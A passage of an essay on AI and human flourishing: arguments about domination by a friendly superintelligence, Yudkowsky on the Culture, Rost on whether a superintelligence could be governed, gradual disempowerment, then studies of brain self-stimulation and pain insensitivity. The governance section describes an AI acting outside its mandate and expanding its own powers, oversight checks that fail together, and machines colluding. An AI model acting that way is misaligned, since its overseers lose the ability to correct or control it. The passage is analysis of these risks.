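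That still wouldn't show the suffering is worth keeping. Ruth's grief doesn't help her brother. He might well have hoped she would miss him, but it is hard to believe he would have wanted her to be in agony when she could have missed him without it. A hedonist will say the agony is a pure loss. Someone who counts fitting emotions as good for people will have to say how much agony they are worth, and whether anyone may impose it on mourners who would rather go without.

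## Autonomy and futures without subordination to AI

If people in Pearce's future disagree about how sad a mourner should be, somebody has to decide. Suppose a superintelligence decides this and every other important matter in Ruth's town, and does so kindly and well. The water is clean, nobody is ill or poor, and when Ruth asks why the tram no longer stops at the harbour, she gets a courteous answer. Many people would still dislike living there, and could have any of three complaints.

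Ruth might complain of lost choice. If the machine picks her job, her doctor and the route of her morning walk, she decides less for herself, even if she would have picked the same ones. Or she might complain of domination. Even if the machine left all those decisions to her, she would make them only as long as it let her. Or she might complain that people have become spectators, who may run their own lives but no longer have much influence over what happens to the world.

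A person can have one of these complaints without the others. A nun in a strict convent makes few choices day to day, but nobody dominates her if she can leave whenever she likes. A young man with a rich, indulgent uncle may do as he pleases all year and still depend on the uncle's goodwill. A citizen of Luxembourg chooses freely, under laws she can help change, but has almost no effect on world history.

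Autonomy includes forming one's own aims, so the number of choices a person has is a poor measure of it. A machine could leave someone every option and still control their life by shaping what they want. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media already threaten people's freedom in this way. These algorithms are not superintelligent, but they can influence thought and behaviour without people noticing, and those people have little power over them.

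### Sparrow's case for stopping the research

Sparrow takes his account of freedom from Philip Pettit, the leading modern philosopher of republicanism. This tradition treats freedom as a matter of who has power over whom. On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, illustrates the idea with a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse is free on the more familiar "negative" view of liberty, since nobody is stopping it, but Pettit says it isn't, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

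Interference is "arbitrary" in this sense when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see them. It need not be random or cruel. A tax interferes with Ruth, but it needn't dominate her if she can challenge it in public and help remove the politicians who passed it.

Sparrow's argument then runs as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. A person is free only if nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in her choices.
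3. Even a friendly superintelligence would have that capacity over everyone.
4. So nobody who lived with one would be free.
5. So people have strong reason to halt research that might lead to one.

Premise 3 might seem doubtful if the machine is friendly. It might interfere only for people's own good, but Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Or it might ask people what they want and then carry out their wishes, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can serve as a tool. But being consulted protects people only if they can act when the consulting stops. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, whereas writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

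Sparrow argues that people would not be free even if designers guaranteed that the machine would never *want* to harm anyone, because it still could if it wanted to. Only a machine that could not act against human interests would leave people free, and he doubts that anyone could build one, or that it would count as a genuine agent. If the machine's motives could never change, any mistake its designers had made about what human interests are would also be permanent.

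Luck compares superintelligence to a flight to explain why this argument matters so much. People board planes despite a small risk of dying because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everybody survived, people would stay at home without needing to know how likely a crash was.

Premise 2 can seem too demanding. Ruth's neighbours could break down her door tonight, so if merely being able to interfere counts as domination, they dominate her too. A republican can reply that the neighbours would have to act together and that the police and other neighbours could stop them, whereas nothing could stop a single superintelligence. This is a good reply, but it suggests that several machines able to restrain one another might threaten freedom less than one would, and that halting the research isn't the only possible remedy.

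The step from 4 to 5 is weaker. Being unfree is bad, but so is watching your brother die of something a machine could have cured. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and says the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed", which they would be in a solved world. His argument shows that those benefits come with a loss of freedom that people often leave out, but to reach a verdict on the research he would also have to show that this loss outweighs the benefits.

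### A dominator of the right kind

Luck tests Sparrow's premises by applying them to God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal idea of God as an agent who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow it. People would also fail what Pettit calls the eyeball test, because they couldn't look such a being in the eye as equals, without fear or flattery. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently also hope that God doesn't exist.

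Some atheists do hope that, and the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds about AI. Even a believer can point out that God's goodness, on Swinburne's account, follows from what God is, while a machine's goodness would depend on whether its engineers had built it properly.

Luck's other argument is secular. He imagines that humanity builds a friendly superintelligence that can't act against human interests, grows decadent on the technology the machine helps create, and sets out to destroy or subdue every other civilisation to protect its luxuries. In a second version, the machine *can* act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the machine dominates humanity, and it is hard to disagree.

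Luck concludes that people should want to be optimally free rather than as free as possible. They should want a suitable agent to be able to stop them when that is right. This agent wouldn't correct every wrong. It might let a parent scold a child too harshly, because the loss of freedom would outweigh the good done by interfering, but it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would damage the care and intimacy that children need.

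Luck grants that people under such a machine would be less free but denies that this would be bad. This is easier to defend than the claim that they would lose no freedom, because he doesn't have to redefine freedom so that a benevolent master doesn't reduce it.

His example of the war still proves less than he needs. The aliens have a claim against being attacked, and the machine protects it. Nothing similar would justify giving a machine power over where Ruth lives or whom she marries. Luck could reply that anything strong enough to stop an interstellar war would have power over her marriage whether or not anyone intended it. But then that power is a price people pay for the protection, which is Sparrow's point. Parents are a weaker comparison still, since children grow out of their parents' control and courts keep an eye on parents in the meantime. (Luck says himself that he isn't arguing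 that adults need supervision as children do.)

In practice, the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, and Sparrow allows for exceptions. They differ most clearly about a case in which everybody somehow knows that the machine is good. A slave who knew that his master would never strike him would have less to fear than other slaves, but he would probably still want to be free. So Sparrow seems right that people would lose something even then, though Luck is right that they might have good reason to accept the loss.

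### The Culture and its Minds

The best-known fictional version of Ruth's well-run town is the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Its citizens are healthy and as good-looking as they choose to be. They have glands that release euphoric drugs on command, and generally live about four hundred years before choosing to die. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run their ships and main settlements. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky calls Banks "the one to beat" among inventors of science-fiction utopias and explains what he would change about the Culture.

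Some of Yudkowsky's criticisms of the Culture follow from his rules for fun. Its citizens face little real challenge, for example, and don't seem to get cleverer as they age. But his main objection is to the Minds. He compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children defeat the White Witch with the help of the lion Aslan, who could have done it without them and more or less does. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense if Lewis had left Aslan out.

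Yudkowsky worries that the Minds take over the role of main character from the people of the Culture. The people need to be needed by somebody, and the Minds don't need them. He asks whether readers would want the Minds around if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom without them. A defender of the Culture might propose laws to stop the Minds from meddling in people's lives, but Yudkowsky says that meddling isn't what bothers him.

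In Banks's novels, the Culture deals with this by doing good works among less advanced civilisations, which Banks describes as the only justification for its citizens' comfortable lives. Yudkowsky finds that unstable because the Minds could do the good works faster, and eventually they would run out of people to rescue. He says that if the citizens' lives aren't worth living for their own sake, those lives should change.

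He would begin with a superintelligence that its builders know to be non-sentient, meaning it has no experiences. Creating a new kind of sentient mind is irreversible, and he doesn't want to make that choice for everyone else. This system would stay off what he calls the playing field while people alive now grew in intelligence at a "eudaimonic" rate, one that suits a flourishing life. Once they had grown up, they could decide for themselves whether the galaxy should contain Minds.

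This helps people who don't want to be spectators a good deal, because a machine without experiences is no more a rival hero than a power station is. It helps less with domination. The machine would have as much power over Ruth as a conscious ruler would, and whether it felt anything while using that power would matter very little to her. One could argue that something without a will of its own can't dominate anybody, just as gravity can't, but this machine, unlike gravity, would plan and act.

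In a comment on the essay, a reader called Zubon raised a different problem. Among billions of people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately. Once one person succeeds, she can make everyone else's efforts pointless, and the original problem returns. The system could hold her back, but Zubon thought it an odd moral stance to restrict one person's intelligence because others aren't ready for anyone that clever.

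Small differences in ambition would be enough to create large gaps in ability. In a hypothetical example, if most people's abilities grew by 2% a year and one enthusiast's grew by 10%, after a century theirs would have increased about sevenfold and hers almost 14,000-fold.

Yudkowsky replied that a system could separate people who grow too fast from others, or slow down their experience of time. If the enthusiast lived through one year for every five on the calendar, her abilities would grow by about 1.9% per calendar year, and she would stay roughly level with her neighbours. Later readers weren't satisfied, and one pointed out that people may care a lot about how fast they live and that those living at different speeds could hardly talk to each other. The same reader thought that if everyone were raised to a common standard, nobody could stand out except by luck or earlier fame. The reader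 instead proposed creating many new people who don't care about status, which raises the same doubts as any other companions made to order.

Both of Yudkowsky's remedies require something powerful enough to slow down a person's mind or wall her off, against her will if necessary. The background system would have to intervene in people's lives to keep things fair between them. Perhaps it should, for the sort of reason Luck gives, but the enthusiast could fairly say that it dominates her.

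### Help that leaves the outcome open

A system that restrained nobody could still do too much for people. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky worries that help could be so strong that a person's choices stop affecting what happens to her, or so reliable that she stops trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds already have.

He gives the example of an AI whose goal is for Ruth to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will make $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250. She seems to have earned 99.975% of her fortune, but if she had done nothing all her life, the AI would have given her the whole million.

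Under this policy, Ruth ends up with $1,000,000 or what she earns, whichever is larger, so her earnings make no difference to her wealth unless they exceed a million. If the AI instead gives her a million to start with and then leaves her alone, she ends up with $1,000,000 plus whatever she earns. This gift is 4,000 times larger, yet every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. Yudkowsky thinks the more generous AI constrains her life less.

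One reader objected that Ruth's future still depends on her in the first case, because she can choose between working for her money and being idle and rich. That's true. The AI has taken away her control over how much money she has, but not over everything she cares about. The same reasoning would apply to her health or her friendships if the AI topped those up too.

Yudkowsky borrows his solution from the law. Courts follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict what will happen to them and plan accordingly. Similarly, a superintelligence could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand, and otherwise not intervene. People could treat these rules as they treat gravity, which they learn to understand so they can build aeroplanes that fly, rather than praying to it to spare them. Another reader compared this to unemployment benefit,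 and said he would much rather have a fixed sum on published terms than have an official decide how much money would be good for him.

Predictable rules protect choice, but they don't satisfy someone who objects to the whole scheme. One reader wrote that he wanted "fundamental choices", not choices within a plan the AI had devised. He added that he would lose all motivation to work if he knew someone had made the rules easier than independent life.

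Withheld help creates a similar grievance. Suppose Ruth breaks her leg on a hillside in one of Bostrom's zones, where the rules keep machines out. On an ordinary hillside, having to wait for human rescuers would just be bad luck. Here, somebody decided that waiting would be better for her, and she may resent that decision as a bright child resents busywork.

Yudkowsky could let the people who live under the rules write and change them. A climber who votes for a hillside without machines has accepted its dangers roughly as a golfer accepts the rules of golf. This answers much of the complaint, but not for people who lose the vote or are born after it. They would need a way to change the rules or another hillside to go to.

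### What each arrangement costs

Different critics of subordination would arrange the world differently. None of the main designs is free, and each leaves somebody with a complaint.

| Design | What it costs | Complaint it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | Cures that come late or never, and a worldwide ban to enforce | Domination by other people, including companies with lesser AI and whoever enforces the ban |
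| Limited background system | Help that people know they could have had | Domination, and lost choice for people who wanted the help |
| Enhanced humans | Risky changes to people's minds, and perhaps a race to keep up | Domination by whoever grows fastest, and spectators among those who stay as they are |
| AI under rules people can contest | Slower decisions, and the loss of good ones that nobody can follow | Domination if people can't contest the AI effectively, and spectators if it does most of the governing |

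The first design, Sparrow's, best answers the complaints but offers the least benefit. If a superintelligence could end a disease that kills a million people a year, a forty-year delay would mean forty million more deaths. A lasting ban would also need inspectors, who would have to watch more and more people as computers got cheaper. In principle, republicans know how to deal with powerful inspectors, by making them answer to courts and voters.

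Enhancement, which Danaher calls the cyborg option, is the only design that tries to close the gap in ability instead of managing it. If everyone's abilities grew at the same pace, nobody would be kept like a pet by someone more capable. Zubon objects that people probably wouldn't grow at the same pace, and some will refuse to be enhanced.

Putting a superintelligence under contestable rules seems like the natural compromise, because it keeps the AI and tries to give people the control over it that Pettit requires. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines whether this could work by imagining a superintelligence with authority over a few problems that ordinary governments can't handle. Democracies keep nearly all their other powers and regularly vote on whether to renew the arrangement. Rost assumes the superintelligence is at least trying to do its job.

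Rost applies six tests: whether the machine's authority is legitimate, whether it is accountable, whether people can correct it or shut it down, whether it avoids dominating them, whether its powers stay limited, and whether the arrangement holds up under stress. He finds that the machine would fail four of them no matter how engineers built it. Better-designed institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the machine's powers and making the arrangement more resilient. For legitimacy and domination, he thinks political philosophers would need new theories, because existing ones assume that rulers and ruled have roughly the same kind of mind.

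A central bank shows what he means. Most citizens can't follow monetary policy, but the bank has a public inflation target, its governor has to answer questions from legislators, and politicians can replace the governor. Each of these checks works because somebody outside the bank understands its work well enough to judge it, and there may be nobody who understands a superintelligence's work that well.

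This could make all the checks fail together. If three independent checks each miss one abuse in ten, all three will miss the same abuse only one time in a thousand. But if they depend on the same understanding and always fail together, all three will miss it one time in ten.

Rost gives two reasons why people might not understand the machine. Its reasoning might be opaque because researchers lack the tools to read it, which better tools could solve. Or it might be incomprehensible, so that people couldn't follow it even if they could see every step. He expects the second, because a machine limited to reasoning people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth putting in charge.

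He may be too pessimistic here. People can often check an answer they could never have found, such as a proof or a railway timetable, and a rule could allow the AI to act only on plans people can check. The AI would still have to give up its best ideas whenever nobody could check them. That loss might be small for Ruth's water supply but large for a new kind of medicine.

There would also be pressure to expand the machine's powers. Legislators who saw it do well in one area would have good reason to hand it another. In a crisis, it might act outside its mandate, save a great many lives and get permission afterwards. Since most problems overlap, it could usually justify extending its own area to include the next one. Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, emergency plans agreed in advance, and independent judges to decide where the boundaries lie. Even if each handover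 of power were democratic and sensible, Ruth's town council could still end up with nothing to decide.

Rost mentions that several superintelligences with different aims could keep one another in check. This is the most likely remedy for domination that he discusses, and it would remove the danger of relying on a single machine. But people would then depend on the machines not colluding. The Culture's citizens are in roughly this position, since their only real protection from a Mind is the other Minds.

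An AI may itself have a claim to autonomy. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that we let children grow up, acquire the freedoms of adults and use them to become powerful. It argues that if an AI had the kind of mind that entitles people to those freedoms, we would have no good reason to refuse them just because it isn't biological. A republican can accept this, but only within limits, because nobody is entitled to unchecked power. An AI could have the freedom of a citizen only if it also lived under laws that others could enforce against it, which would be easier with an AI about as capable as a person than with one far more capable. Yudkowsky's non-sentient system would have no such claim to freedom, provided that its builders were right that it felt nothing.

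### Losing control without a takeover

People could also become subordinate to AI without anyone building an AI to rule them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and take part. If machines do all this better, organisations that keep humans involved will lose out to those that don't.

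For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to care what its citizens think. Citizens might try to use politics to protect their place in the economy, but the companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. Citizens could lose influence this way even if no AI system turned against them. Kulveit and colleagues say it could happen without any single dramatic advance in AI, and they don't think making each system obey its designers would be enough to prevent it.

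Banning superintelligence wouldn't be enough to prevent subordination to AI, because many less powerful systems could still replace clerks, soldiers and advisers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled for long enough, voters and legislators would have time to react. Even if uninterrupted progress is uncertain, it can still be sensible to plan for it.

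*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts a gentler result. It argues that if AI companies carry on as they are, humanity will quite likely survive and live well, but on a tiny share of the universe's resources and with no prospect of getting more. People mistreat farm animals because they want something from them, but a mature superintelligence would want nothing from humans. Keeping them in comfort would take very little of its resources, so even a slight concern for their welfare might be enough. It also wouldn't need to order them about, since people can be fully constrained without feeling coerced, as they are by the laws of physics.

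People would lose room to grow. The essay gives an estimate of about four billion galaxies within reach. A billionth of that would be four galaxies, which is ample for Ruth and everyone she could ever meet. But nobody with a small, fixed share of matter could grow to match the strongest machines, and the share would run out sooner in the very distant future. The essay therefore favours a long pause before building a superintelligence. Humanity could wait a thousand years and still have almost all of those galaxies within reach. Other dangers might destroy humanity in the meantime, but nearly all of them come from people, and a species that could agree on such a pause could probably agree to deal with them too.

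That last argument is clever but a bit hasty, because a treaty on AI chips might hold while one on engineered viruses failed. Readers also questioned whether people would live comfortably. One thought that outcome very fragile, since machines that valued people slightly less would let them die out and machines that valued them slightly more would share power with them. Another pointed out that an ordinary person can't get a few dollars out of a billionaire just because the billionaire wouldn't miss them. The best reply was that people do spend a little on saving endangered species, and a similar fraction of the machines' resources would be plenty to support humans. Either way, people would live under the machines' domination, on whatever the machines chose to leave them.

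Some people doubt that subordination to AI would make much difference to anyone, since most individuals have never controlled the world they live in. A single person hardly ever decides an election or moves a price. Nobody asked most people whether they wanted smartphones, or whether their jobs should move abroad. Yet most people are fairly happy, and find meaning in their families, work and hobbies. If distant bankers and officials already decide so much, it isn't obvious why replacing those decision-makers with machines should matter to most people, especially if the machines govern better and everybody gets richer.

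This is a strong answer to the complaint about becoming spectators, at least for people who never expected to be anything else. Yudkowsky's worry that humans would no longer be the main characters may appeal mostly to people who hoped to be one. But the answer has a limit, because much of what Ruth shapes is local. She persuaded a council to leave a breakwater unrepaired, and she would notice if the council stopped mattering.

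It is a much weaker answer to domination. Ruth's vote may be worth almost nothing by itself, but a few million votes can remove a government, and that possibility protects her even in years when she doesn't vote. Rulers have also needed ordinary people to work and carry out their orders, so a general strike or a mutiny could bring them down. Ruth would lose both protections if machines did the work and held the power, even though her daily routine might not change on the day it happened.

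People who expect a comfortable decline for humanity often cite aristocrats, who lost most of their power through industrialisation but whose descendants live longer and in better health than eighteenth-century dukes did. However, the aristocrats lost that power to people who became their equals, and their descendants can vote, sue and stand for office like everyone else. A superintelligence that merely treated humans well would give humans much less than that.

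## Laboratory and clinical evidence on pleasure, wanting and pain

Nobody could promise people lasting happiness without knowing how the brain produces it. Wireheading would work only if engineers could switch pleasure on directly. Pearce's programme would work only if they could also remove suffering while keeping the protection that pain gives people. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions in studies of rats, a few patients with electrodes in their brains, and people who have never felt pain.

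### Rats and patients who stimulated their own brains

The best-known experiment began partly by accident. In an account reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, the psychologist James Olds recalls that he and his colleagues at McGill University first planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds was then giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current in an open field when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one.

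Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would press a lever when the only reward was a brief pulse of current to the brain. A rat whose lever delivered no current pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because the lever was in front of the only opening in the box, and then five times an hour or less. When the lever delivered current, some of Olds's rats pressed it as often as 5,000 times an hour and continued for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

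The rats' pressing shows only that the current made them press again. It doesn't show that they felt pleasure, although Olds called the sites "pleasure centers". Someone with a mosquito bite may likewise scratch it repeatedly without enjoying it.

Human patients can say what they feel. The psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in the brains of dozens of patients at Tulane University. In 1972 he described B-19, a 24-year-old man he was trying to make heterosexual. The experiment is notorious today because of that aim. B-19 pressed a button to stimulate his own brain up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds. Heath wrote that B-19 felt pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested when the staff disconnected him.

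Berridge has since questioned whether the electrode gave B-19 much pleasure, because a strong urge to press again would explain most of what he did. Berridge may be right, but Heath reported that B-19 said it felt good. The doubt is more convincing for one of the two men in Heath's earlier study, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963). He kept pressing because he felt that he was about to recall a memory, and was frustrated that he never quite could. According to the paper's abstract, patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

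A case from 1986 is the closest thing to a long trial of wireheading at home. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Surgeons had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but it also gave her erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Sometimes she begged someone to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

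The patient had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, and asked others to take the stimulator away, which people don't usually do with something that is simply making them happy. These facts count against the reading a hedonist could give, that she was having a wonderful time and the harm fell on her family. The case suggests that a person can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. A single case can't show how often that would happen, or whether a better-placed electrode would have given her the pleasure without the compulsion.

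### Wanting without liking

Berridge's experiments help explain how someone could press a button so often while getting little pleasure from it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought that wanting a reward and liking it necessarily went together. Most researchers also believed that the chemical messenger dopamine produced the pleasure.

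To separate wanting from liking, researchers measured wanting by how hard an animal would work for a reward, and liking by its facial expressions. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. It reacts this way even when the experimenter puts the liquid straight into its mouth, so it doesn't have to want the sugar enough to go and get it.

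Berridge and Terry Robinson then used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the reward systems of some rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved next to a full bowl. But when sugar reached their tongues, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did.

Raising dopamine had the opposite effect on effort. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes studies in which animals with extra dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet food, ate more and worked harder for it, but their facial expressions still showed no reliable increase in liking.

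An older experiment is even closer to wireheading. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes that made rats eat whenever the current was on. The rats showed more signs of disgust while they ate. They did not lick their lips more, as they should have if the current had made food taste better.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Berridge and Robinson use addiction to argue that dopamine is not pleasure. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine were pleasure, people with an addiction would enjoy each dose more and could get by on less, but nobody who has treated them thinks this happens.

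The word "liking" needs care here, because a rat's facial reactions are only evidence of pleasure. A rat might lick its lips as a reflex, without feeling anything. But these reactions weaken when the rat is full and strengthen when it is hungry, so they depend on more than the sugar's chemistry. If they were not evidence of pleasure, lever pressing would hardly be better evidence.

Engineers trying to design a future around pleasure could mistakenly select for craving. If they tested a thousand electrode sites in volunteers and kept the one that people chose to stimulate most, they would have found the site people most want stimulated, and whether it also produced pleasure would be a matter of luck. Asking the volunteers how they feel would help, though someone desperate for the next pulse may not report their feelings reliably.

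Engineers might still be able to increase pleasure. *On the physiology of jouissance* lists several small "hot-spots" where the brain's own opioids seem to produce liking. In rats, injecting a tiny amount of an opioid-like drug into one of these spots can more than double the lip-licking. Injecting the same drug a few millimetres away makes the rat eat more without seeming to enjoy the food more. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson's view that wanting depends on "large and robust" systems and liking on "smaller and fragile" ones. Pleasure is therefore harder to target than craving. These experiments also lasted hours, so they don't show whether anyone could keep the effect going for a lifetime.

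Stimulating the brain a few millimetres off target can also do harm. Doctors treating a 65-year-old woman for Parkinson's disease stimulated a point 2 mm below the one that relieved her symptoms, and she became severely depressed. The depression lifted after they stopped the stimulation.

### Jo Cameron

A Scottish woman in her mid-sixties had a normally very painful operation on her thumb joint. She went home the next day having taken only paracetamol, and said she had felt nothing. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*. They don't name her, but Peter Attia's *What if you never felt pain or anxiety* identifies her from a newspaper story as Jo Cameron.

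She had accidentally cut and burned herself all her life, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled her burning flesh. The wounds healed quickly and left little scarring. Very hot chilli peppers gave her a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. She also often lost her keys and forgot words mid-sentence.

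Habib and colleagues found that she carried a common variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes. She was also missing about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which they named *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects. Her son, who had inherited the deletion but not the FAAH variant, felt less pain than most people but more than she did.

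Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, worked out how the missing stretch could have this effect. When they removed the same stretch from human kidney cells, *FAAH* gene activity fell by about half. This is good evidence about the enzyme because they made the change themselves and could compare edited cells with unedited ones.

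The evidence about her happiness is much weaker. Mikaeili and colleagues compared her skin cells with those of four other women and found 1,145 genes that were at least twice as active or less than half as active in hers. One of them was ten times as active and makes a protein that may protect against depression. With one patient and more than a thousand differences, nobody can say which of them made her cheerful, or whether any did.

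The researchers also noticed her because she was unusual. They would not know about an anxious woman with the same DNA who had avoided surgery. Even if they had picked the woman they studied at random from everyone with this combination, finding one carefree person would be consistent with as many as 95% of the others being anxious, by the usual statistical standard.

Drugs that imitate Cameron's condition by blocking FAAH have done badly so far. Mikaeili and colleagues note that companies spent twenty years developing them and that none had reached clinical use. One killed a volunteer in a trial, apparently because it also acted on other targets. Cameron has had low FAAH since before she was born, and her brain may have developed differently as a result, so an adult who takes a pill might not get the same benefits.

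### Children who cannot feel pain

Most people born unable to feel pain are much less fortunate. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) began with a boy in northern Pakistan who earned money by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about fourteen after jumping off the roof of a house.

They then studied six children from three related families. None had ever felt pain, though all could feel touch and pressure. All had bitten their lips or tongues when they were small, and two had lost a third of their tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped. The older ones had learned to act hurt after a football tackle.

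In all three families, both copies of a gene called *SCN9A* were faulty. This gene makes a sodium channel, NaV1.7, a kind of gate that lets pain-sensing nerves fire. In laboratory cells, the normal channel carried more than sixty times as much current as any faulty version, and cells with a faulty version carried no more current than cells without the channel.

The injuries tend to cause lasting problems in adulthood. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* describes destroyed joints, most often in the ankles, hips and lower back, as almost universal. *The suffering of those who cannot feel pain* (Tourne and Lawler, 2022) describes two sisters in France with a condition of this kind who can get about only on crutches or in wheelchairs. Their father first realised something was wrong when the elder girl was learning to walk and left a trail of blood behind her without seeming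 to mind.

The share of people with congenital insensitivity to pain who die young is uncertain. MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain* says that repeated injuries often shorten life, and Geoffrey Woods, one of Cox's co-authors, has said that many of the men he knew with the condition in Britain were dead by their late twenties after doing something dangerous. But Cox and colleagues mention no increase in early deaths in the families they studied. Both could be right because there are so few patients. Even if none of six children dies early, the true risk could be almost 40%. Doctors are also more likely to write about patients who do dangerous things than about careful patients with the same gene, so published cases may exaggerate the risk.

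Losing the ability to feel pain doesn't make people happy either. One person with congenital insensitivity to pain told MEL Magazine that it had badly affected their mental health, partly because adults kept telling them as a child that they might not live to eighteen. Insensitivity to pain may not even end physical suffering. Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, describe a woman with two faulty copies of *SCN9A* who broke her pelvis, probably while giving birth, and walked on it for two months without knowing. She damaged a nerve, and six years later she still felt electric shocks in her legs and squeezing in her pelvis, both of which she now calls pain.

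Mutations in the same gene can also cause too much pain. *Pain That Challenges Survival* describes a 30-year-old man who had up to three attacks of crushing pain a day because a faulty channel activated too easily. Going to the toilet could set one off. He gave up work and attempted suicide several times. His pain didn't warn him of any danger, so reducing it would not have left him less protected.

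### Whether a warning can work without hurting

The children with faulty *SCN9A* genes show that removing pain's warning altogether is dangerous, but Pearce wants to keep a warning. Cameron has reached old age, married and raised two children, which seems more encouraging, but she kept burning herself, and arthritis had ruined her hip before it bothered her. Luck and fast healing probably protected her more than a gentler warning did, so her case is better evidence that people can live without anxiety than that they can live safely without pain.

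A closer test of Pearce's idea came from the surgeon Paul Brand, who treated people with leprosy, a disease that can destroy feeling in the hands and feet. Brand's team built gloves and socks with pressure sensors that set off a light or a sound when the wearer was about to injure himself. Patients often ignored the warning and finished what they were doing. The team then replaced the lights and sounds with an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel. The shock got the patients' attention, but some switched the device off before doing something they knew would trigger it.

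This is a serious but not decisive difficulty for Pearce's suggestion of artificial damage detectors. Brand's patients had ordinary minds and were given a warning light, while Pearce wants to change the mind itself so that a small drop in pleasure matters a great deal to the person. Nobody appears to have created a person, or even a mouse, with such a mind.

Drug companies are trying something more modest, which is to reduce pain temporarily. Cox and colleagues hoped in 2006 that blocking NaV1.7 would lead to safer painkillers, but the resulting drugs have mostly disappointed in trials. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs*, about two littermates that didn't react to their fractures and burns, gives one possible reason. It cites evidence that losing NaV1.7 stops pain mainly where the nerve enters the central nervous system, and many drugs may not reach that point in sufficient amounts.

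A related channel, NaV1.8, has been a more useful drug target. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Vertex's drug suzetrigine, which blocks NaV1.8, for moderate to severe short-term pain. In two trials with about 1,000 patients each, suzetrigine reduced pain over 48 hours more than a placebo did, by an average of about 1 point on a ten-point scale after tummy tucks and 0.6 after bunion surgery. It did no better than a standard combination of an opioid and paracetamol.

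For sciatica, which lasts much longer, Vertex announced in December 2024 that pain had fallen by about 2 points with both suzetrigine and the placebo. These trials are far larger and better controlled than the evidence about Cameron, and their results are much less dramatic. A drug that takes a point off a patient's pain for two days is welcome after surgery, but it is far from abolishing suffering.

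### Whether people have a normal level of happiness

Even a treatment that worked might wear off. Pearce's case for changing the brain rests partly on the hedonic treadmill. In the classic 1978 study of it, Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 of their neighbours and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, the neighbours at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0.

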